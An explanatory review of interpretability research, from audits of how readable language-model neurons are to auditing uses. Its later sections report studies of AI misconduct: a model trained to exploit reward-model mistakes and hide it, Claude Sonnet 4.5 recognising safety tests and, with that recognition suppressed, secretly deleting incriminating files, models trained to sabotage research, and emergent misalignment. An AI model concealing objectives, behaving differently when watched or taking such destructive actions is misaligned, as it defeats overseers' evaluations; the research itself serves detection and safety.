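A model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it, but most researchers moved away from neurons around 2023, after audits of language models found very few that anyone could describe. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in a current model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. By then, the models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron had all changed.

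### Automated explanations and sparse probes

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed a procedure for labelling neurons and applied it to GPT-2. GPT-4 writes a description of a neuron, and the procedure scores the description by the correlation between predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues later used the same procedure on autoencoder features. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

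This kind of score falls quickly if a neuron has more than one role. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 10 tokens out of 100, five about boats and five about taxes, and inactive on the rest. A description that covers boats perfectly but leaves out taxes scores 0.69. If the neuron also responds to five tokens about music, the same description scores 0.55. A low score can therefore mean either that no description fits the neuron or that the description needs to be slightly longer.

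Sparse probing starts from a property, such as whether a text is in French, instead of a neuron. A researcher trains a probe to detect the property using only k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does about as well as one that uses the whole layer, a single neuron tracks the property. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the probe has to combine information from many neurons.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to look for more than 100 properties in Pythia models. Early layers mostly represented properties with combinations of neurons, while the middle layers had some neurons that each seemed dedicated to one property of the context. Sparse probing can find readable neurons but can't measure what share of neurons is readable, because it gives no information about neurons that match none of the chosen properties.

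### Circuits made of neurons

A group of neurons can carry out a task even if no one can describe them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should continue with "are" and "is" respectively. In harder pairs, another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb.

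Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. For each neuron, the researchers estimated

attribution = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed sentence) × (rate at which m rises with the activation)

If a neuron's activation is 1.5 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and each extra unit of activation raises m by 0.2, its attribution is 0.2. The neurons with the highest attributions formed the circuit. Arora and colleagues then set all other neurons to their average activations and calculated

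faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with every neuron averaged) / (m for the full model − m with every neuron averaged)

A result of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the model's full preference for the right verb. A reverse test replaced the activations of the circuit's neurons with their averages and left the other neurons on, which should give 0 if the circuit is complete. With 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests.

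Circuits made of autoencoder features were about the same size as circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output mixes all the neurons together, so its individual numbers need not mean anything. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. The same distinction affects some older evidence against neurons, because the BERT "neurons" whose meaning seemed to change between collections of text were also numbers in a layer's output.

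A better way of calculating attributions closed the rest of the gap. The usual method averages the rate over several steps between the two sentences, which here took ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one. It freezes the nonlinear steps at their values for the given prompt, much as attribution graphs freeze attention.

They also returned to the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as mapping the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. A practical benefit of building circuits from neurons is that they don't need the error term that circuits of autoencoder features need to account for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

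This is good evidence that the task does not require a learned list of features. But choosing between "is" and "are" is a narrow task, the attention heads kept working throughout the test, and a circuit can be small even if each neuron in it is hard to describe.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Cammarata calls his October 2026 essay an informal working hypothesis. Part of it reinterprets examples he helped make famous. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

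The 2020 evidence that the neuron had two unrelated meanings was that images optimised to activate it contained parts of both cats and cars. The neuron could also be detecting a shape that cats and cars share, because optimisation can produce that shape by drawing either one. A more direct test would use drawings of V shapes with no cat or car in them, like the artificial curves that helped confirm the curve detectors.

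In the car circuit, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata writes, however, that nothing reads the combination, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. He says it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

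Even when a neuron does have unrelated meanings, superposition may not be the cause. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things from the explanation that the network stores more features than it has neurons. The features could have directions at right angles to one another that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the network had at least as many neurons as features.

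Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, and points to a result from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into parts. VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If the neurons were storing many extra features, one might expect it to find more parts than neurons.

### How a neuron acquires related meanings

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new meanings that branch off from its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the phrase and the letters were unrelated, although each step made sense.

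Under superposition, a network can put any two features in the same neuron as long as they rarely interfere, so a researcher learns almost nothing about the features from finding them together. Under recursive generalization, the features share a neuron for a reason, and a researcher can find it by studying the neuron itself, without first training an autoencoder.

The explanation may be too easy to confirm, because people can find a link between many pairs of things after the fact, as they sometimes did with random sentences in the BERT study. Training history provides a better test. If the explanation is right, "do it yourself" should appear only after "diy". Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they gained meanings close to their existing ones instead of arbitrary new ones.

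### Retraining InceptionV1

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size, on the same amount of data, with design changes that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new versions to be easily interpretable.

The versions varied 300-fold in size. Where a smaller network had one neuron for a broad category, such as many kinds of car, larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds. This differs from the simple theory of superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will make unrelated features share a neuron.

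The retraining is the clearest evidence that networks themselves can become more readable. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, so the improvement didn't come only from newer ways of looking at neurons. The retraining is weaker evidence about language models, which process different data and have a different structure.

By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained AlexNet, an even older image network, more completely and understandably than neurons did. The result fits Cammarata's view that older designs can be hard to read, but it also shows that trained networks do not always have readable neurons.

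### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Before looking at the figure, it helps to know how its neurons differ from those in GPT-2. Each one computes two totals from a token's list of numbers x and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here g and u are lists of weights. The first total works as a gate, because SiLU leaves a large positive total almost unchanged and shrinks a large negative one almost to zero. If the gate total is 3, the activation is 5.7 when the other total is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate total is −3 and the other is −2, the activation is only 0.28.

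A neuron of this type can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Counting poles gives a higher share with one job than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those neurons may still have two different jobs, one at each pole. GPT-2's neurons can barely go below zero, so whether poles or neurons were counted hardly mattered in the 2023 audit.

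The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He would treat the weak responses as related to a single function in each neuron, but a stricter auditor could count several functions.

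With better tools, some of a neuron's apparent roles can disappear. An automated tool gave the Titanic neuron unrelated roles because it analyzed only the preceding text, and so missed that many of these activations occurred just before "boat". Cammarata puts the share of strong activations that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% in the sets he examined more closely, though the samples were small.

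He warns against relying on any single score, and says he kept the 90% figure because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is a reasonable position for an exploratory essay, but the figure was the easiest part for readers to repeat, and it came without a fixed rule that others could apply to another model.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Cammarata and his colleagues had planned to publish technical results on language models and did so three weeks after the article appeared.

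### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP block consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers asked whether weak activations matter, how many functions a neuron has, and whether a short description can predict its behaviour.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and layer. The language-model loss rose by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, since the rest contribute much less to predictions. Whether a 2.9% rise is small depends on the purpose, as it did with the autoencoder for GPT-4.

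Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing the earlier parts of the model that activated it and the later parts that used its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. An exception was a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

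Grouping by connections changes what counts as a job. If the model uses a neuron in the same way for two texts on different subjects, the researchers count one job. They treat similarity of subject matter as secondary. This definition is sensible if the aim is to explain how the model computes its answer, but it means their results can't be compared directly with audits that judged only the texts.

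AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than finding every such passage in a large collection. Suppose one passage in 100 strongly activates a neuron, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that do and 95% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, it would flag 95 that activate the neuron and 495 that don't, so only 16% of its flags would be correct.

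A harder test was to predict activations token by token. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description:

share recovered = (damage undone by the predicted values) / (most damage that could be undone)

On average, the predicted values undid 73% as much damage as the best possible replacement could. For example, if switching off a neuron did 0.010 of damage and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008, the predicted values would undo about 0.0058. This test shows more than whether a label can sort texts, because the predicted values have to work inside the model.

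Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised known examples would be less likely to make this possible. Still, Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their claims are strongest for activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

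*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions how far such results extend to unfamiliar text. It calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, unusual tokens that make models misbehave, and random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

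This request is fair, since the BERT study had shown how much a label can depend on the choice of texts. The record-high activations on newly written texts partly meet it, because those texts were not in the original collection. But the agents wrote them to match a description, so they don't show what else might activate the neuron.

### Looking at what neurons write

A neuron's description usually covers the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap also asked what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects have little in common, and the automated description doesn't mention John, but in both cases the neuron helps the model produce the name "John".

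They identified such contributions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the tool that Gurnee and colleagues had used to study unspoken concepts. It can also translate a neuron's fixed output into words. If w is the list of numbers that a neuron in layer l writes, J(l) is the lens's table of average effects for that layer, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final residual stream into word scores, then

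word scores = U J(l) w

The highest scores belong to words that the neuron tends to promote when its activation is positive. A negative activation reverses the signs. The gate of the "John" neuron is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron promotes the words with the lowest scores.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(l). It treats every layer as representing words in the same way, and its results tend to be unreadable in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-lens as a correction for changes between layers. The J-lens still gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of a model, and its averages can miss an effect that a neuron has only in particular contexts.

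A researcher can also mistake common words for meaningful readings. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a version of the lens that seemed to win in 7 of 11 layers. But across all prompts, its top word was always one of nine generic filler words. This was one attempt on a small model, but it is a good reason to check lens readings with interventions.

Shone and Dunlap did check theirs by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They used the results to reconsider three common reasons for avoiding neurons.

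One was that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron, for example, counts here as contributing a single concept, although an audit of its input texts could reasonably call it polysemantic.

Another concern was that representations change between layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This makes neurons throughout a model easier to compare, because researchers do not need a separate dictionary for each layer.

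The third concern was that models spread facts over many neurons. The researchers agree that they do, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented related concepts. For example, a model can use the same "John" neuron in facts about software and the Bible, while other neurons supply the information that distinguishes those facts. A person can read such a group even though no single neuron contains the fact.

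The study came from a different company and covered a different model than the one Tigges and colleagues tested, so its agreement with their results adds useful evidence that individual neurons are a reasonable place to start. In a second article, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for safety work, including detecting harmful text.

### Models, tools and definitions

The change from 1.7% to 90% is too large to attribute to better models alone, especially since in a 2022 audit Elhage and colleagues had already judged about a third of the neurons in ordinary transformers to be interpretable.

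| Audit | Model | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary transformers with up to 40 layers | A person finds one rule for at least 80% of a neuron's strongest activations | About 35% |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 | A neuron passes the most generous automated measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | A pole has one main job, often with related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

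The 2022 and 2023 audits covered different models, but both models were ordinary transformers that predated the recent changes. Much of the twentyfold gap between their results probably comes from how the researchers measured readability. GPT-4 had to write a description good enough to predict a neuron's activations, while the human readers mainly had to recognise a pattern in examples that strongly activated it.

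The definition changed again in 2026. Cammarata's standard allows offshoots and splits a neuron into two poles. Tigges and colleagues group activations by their role in the network, and Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes. Each choice can make inputs that seem unrelated count as a single job. Some of these changes correct mistakes, such as missing that "boat" is the next word, so a higher score is not necessarily inflated.

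The evidence that the models themselves became more readable is strongest in vision, where Cammarata retrained a network with new design choices and the same amount of data. For language models, the equivalent test would be to run the same audit, with the same thresholds and explaining model, on GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B. If GPT-2 also scored close to 90%, it would mean that its neurons were already readable in 2023 and the old tools missed it. If it scored much lower, it would mean that the models had become more readable.

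### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

Within each dense family, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

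| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The title of the study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, is a reply to Cammarata, but the results don't contradict his estimate. A larger model could use more neurons, each with a clear function, because it stores more information and makes finer distinctions. The results are evidence, though, that sparsity alone doesn't make a large model easy to understand. Describing every neuron needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, at ten words each, would take almost 3 million words.

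Researchers rarely need such a full account. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain a model's choice between two forms of a verb. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 features per token, but it left out part of what the MLP blocks compute. A short explanation has to cover less of the model's behaviour or be less accurate.

The study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but only when researchers test them on the tokens the router sends to them. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens in advance.

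It has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Their headline figure also leaves out a shared expert that is always active. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. The model is still sparse by either count, but less so than the original figure suggests. A separate labelling study is planned to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

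### From readable neurons to an understood network

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. He wrote that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Media Monitor*. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network they understand, so the estimate is best treated as a judgement of how much work remains.

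Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true. A person may be able to describe a neuron without knowing when the rest of the network will use it, how attention heads move its information between tokens, or how it combines with thousands of other neurons. Errors also accumulate. If an explanation depends on ten descriptions, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%.

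This also supports Potts's second criticism, that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier. The criticism goes too far if it includes finding useful units, because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. It is much stronger if it is limited to explaining a complete computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind came closer to this narrower criticism, calling the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

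Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he considers his results encouraging but limited, and does not yet know how important it is to study neurons in combination.

The existing prediction tests mostly don't answer that question, because Tigges and colleagues measured how well a description could replace one neuron. Nanda and colleagues had gone further in their small addition network, replacing most of the neurons at once with values from a formula. A comparable test for a language model would replace many neurons at once with predictions from their descriptions and measure which of the model's abilities remained.

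## Practical use: what understanding has been good for

Researchers can use a partial explanation of a network long before they have a complete one. Since 2025 they have used features, directions and neurons to search for hidden objectives, check models before release and find out why training went wrong. Several of these studies also tried an easier method, such as searching the training data, which sometimes worked just as well.

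### A model with a planted objective

An auditor who looks only at a model's answers may see that it behaves well without learning why. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover the reason. They needed a model whose objective they already knew, so they planted an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The objective concerned reward models, the networks that AI companies use to score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model imitates human ratings and can make mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They generated fake paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that described these mistakes as real, and trained Haiku further on these documents.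 Then they trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 mistakes and to avoid admitting that it was doing so.

The model also began to exploit the other five, although this training had not rewarded it for doing so. When a prompt included a news article about a new fictional mistake, the model sometimes exploited that too, even while answering a question about something else. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, had less effect. A version trained without the fake documents did this much less. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

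### Four teams of auditors

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three received its weights and its training data, in which about 450 of 4.5 million texts were fake documents. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies. To succeed, a team had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and identify more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

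| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Working hours, all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, autoencoders | A feature for reward-model mistakes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, autoencoders | Odd replies, then a feature for reward-model mistakes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Odd replies, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

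One researcher made Team 1's discovery. The organisers had planned only one team with autoencoders, but a member in New York found the fake documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others in California were awake. The organisers then split the team so that the rest could carry on. The difference between 1.5 and 31 hours therefore partly reflects the luck or skill of one researcher compared with a group.

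That researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about mistakes in reward models. The training texts that activated it most strongly were the fake documents. Once a team had found these, it could get the full list of mistakes by searching the data or asking the model.

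Team 3 did not use the model's internals, although it was allowed to. It wrote the start of the model's reply as private notes that broke off after "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which came from the fake documents. Before the team could search the data for these terms, it found a fake document by luck, through an invented name the model had used in another text.

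The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 suggests that access to the training data mattered more than access to the weights. Both teams could study the model itself only through its replies, but Team 3 could also check its suspicions against the training data. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the model's planted behaviours. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so the times in the table can't be used to rank the methods.

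### A search engine does nearly as well

Marks and colleagues at first thought Team 1 had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. They then tried semantic search, which uses a small separate language model to rank texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, a fake document ranked 20th. Someone reading the data at random would have needed to read about 10,000 texts to find one.

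The search did not use the internals of the model under investigation, so it could not have revealed anything hidden there. Perhaps the autoencoder had also only matched one text about misbehaving AI with others on the same subject. The search needed fewer resources and would have been enough for this step of the audit.

Searching the training data for texts similar to a model's odd behaviour fails when the behaviour doesn't resemble its cause. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A search for similar texts finds other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for reward-model mistakes are active alongside those for cooking, and an auditor can use them to find the documents that caused the behaviour.

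Anthropic adds that switching these features on and off shows that they cause the model to add the chocolate. The full paper is more cautious. Steering did pick out the relevant features, but only at high strength, and strengthening a feature sometimes made the behaviour less likely instead of more likely. The researchers didn't know why. The experiment shows that the features affect the behaviour, but not how.

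The researchers found another shortcut at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Across 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active at that marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them were about reward-model mistakes. An auditor could read all 83 without knowing what to look for. Semantic search can't be used this way, because the marker has no subject to search for. The researchers thought of this method only after they noticed one of the features there, so it still needs a test on a model whose secret nobody involved knows.

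Some methods that require no access to the model's internals also worked. When the researchers had the model continue a text about the assistant, outside the usual chat format, 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the planted mistakes. The model had been trained to conceal this information when responding as the assistant, but the training carried over poorly to other kinds of text. These methods might fail on a model that was better at concealment.

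Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but they would need more blind tests to know whether it does in practice. The exercise was easier than a real audit in one important way, because a few hundred documents spelled out the answer. A real model may pick up a bad objective from millions of examples that never mention it.

Later work has made the auditing game easier to repeat and somewhat harder. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Anthropic has held another blind game with three models it had trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model using their tool for turning activations into written descriptions. These agents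 did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data, which no team had managed in the original game.

### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

In 2025, Anthropic used interpretability on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. The model had done well in safety tests, but it often remarked that it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. If so, the model might behave worse with real users.

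Counting only the tests in which the model made no such remark could still give too favourable a result, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company looked for this unspoken recognition in the model's activations. Anthropic believed this was the first inspection of its kind for a leading model.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. For each feature, they calculated

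change = average activation in the final version − average activation in the early version

They did this on several sets of prompts, including invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On these scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content had grown most. Features for machine-generated text and fictional content were also among the ten that had grown most on some of the tests. On ordinary documents, the features had hardly changed.

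For the invented scenarios, the researchers measured only the activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the increase couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

A simpler comparison agreed. It uses only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens, and exaggerates the difference between an old and a new model:

exaggerated score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

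If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, and α is 1, its exaggerated score is 4. When Anthropic chose tokens using these exaggerated scores, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the resulting answers identified scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, and often earlier. So the researchers could have discovered the trend without an autoencoder. But the method could not show how the model would have acted if it had believed the scenario was real.

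### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the recognition

To answer that question, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four were computed from pairs of prompts, without an autoencoder. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

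In 100 scenarios that offered a temptation to misbehave, the normal model never did so, and more than 80% of its responses mentioned that it was in a test. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was between 0 and 5%.

Steering can damage a model, so a rise in bad behaviour might have had nothing to do with tests. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some of the directions may also have carried information about ethics, although their labels and the prompts behind them did not suggest it.

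In one scenario, the model played an assistant at a company that had been sharing trade secrets, and could delete the incriminating files unobserved. It normally refused to delete them, without saying that this might be a test. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal direction for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect what the model does even when it doesn't mention the test. The altered model also didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when such models misbehave, so the intervention may have weakened its reasoning.

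The effect varied a lot between tests. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Even the worst result on the tempting scenarios was below the rate of about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. Recognition of tests therefore explained only part of the improvement over the older model.

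Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. It collected 1,000 responses from an early version of the model, which misbehaved more often, and used the four main features to predict which responses would be bad. Among responses that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The features may help prevent misbehavior in some scenarios, but they account for little of the variation between responses.

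Directions from simple pairs of prompts had similar effects when used for steering, so autoencoder features were not essential for that step. The features were mainly useful earlier, for finding changes that nobody had specified in advance. The most direct alternative to these methods would be to write tests that the model can't tell from real use. Such tests are hard to make, and Anthropic says it needs them too. It reports that its later model Sonnet 5 seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

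### Personas behind bad advice

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has the same effect. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

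The researchers wanted to know why such narrow training had such a broad effect. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and narrowed the list in steps:

1. They ran the original and the retrained models on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had changed.
2. They took the 1,000 features that looked most promising by their increase.
3. They raised each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
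4. They lowered the ten features in the retrained models to see whether this reduced the misalignment.
5. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

Several of the ten corresponded to a kind of character, and the most effective was one the team called the "toxic persona". Raising it made the original model misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. On this account, the training had strengthened a type of character that the model already represented, one that gives bad answers about everything, rather than teaching the model a separate bad habit for each subject.

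The researchers chose the features for their effect on misalignment, so showing that raising them causes misalignment adds little evidence. It is more persuasive that the same features worked in several models trained on different subjects, and that lowering them had the opposite effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that a direction found by studying an already misaligned model might only describe the result of the training that misaligned it. Its experiments therefore extract the persona directions before that training and compare them with random directions.

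In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature comparison on four open models. When they raised a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a training collection for text linked to these features. They kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, so ordinary human writing is a plausible source of the personas.

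OpenAI's study included two simpler alternatives. The first was to repair a model by training it on good examples, and 200 of these completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure-code training. This repair didn't require knowing about the toxic persona. The second was to diagnose the problem by reading the model's written reasoning, if it produces any. After training that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's o3-mini referred to itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona", but only sometimes, and GPT-4o writes no such reasoning before it answers.

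The feature was most useful as a warning. Its average activation separated the misaligned models from the others in the study, even when measured on only one prompt. In some cases it signalled misalignment before the test questions produced any misaligned answers. A company could check such a feature throughout training at little cost, but it would still need the test questions, because a model could become misaligned in a way that doesn't involve this persona.

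### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a trait that someone has named, such as a tendency to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an automated procedure needs only a description of the trait in words to produce two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The vector v is the average of the first group minus the average of the second. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations h:

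h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations extend along v. Suppression is useful after finetuning, which can unintentionally change a model's character. Researchers later made ten such vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality traits, and found that they could combine them.

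This is the simple "difference in means" method that beat autoencoder features in AxBench, so there is little reason to train an autoencoder first for a trait that someone can name. OpenAI's procedure has an advantage when nobody knows which trait has changed, because it compares all the features and leaves the naming until the end.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

A model's own neurons need no training. In the second part of their 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether this makes them practical for safety work on open models. To find a neuron for a subject, they used the passages that most activate each neuron, an automated description of it, and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search then chose the neuron.

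The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their use is therefore fairly narrow, because a company with labelled examples is better off training a classifier. Google DeepMind found much the same when it compared autoencoders with plain probes. The neurons can help when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

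The results for steering were better. Adding a neuron's fixed output to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

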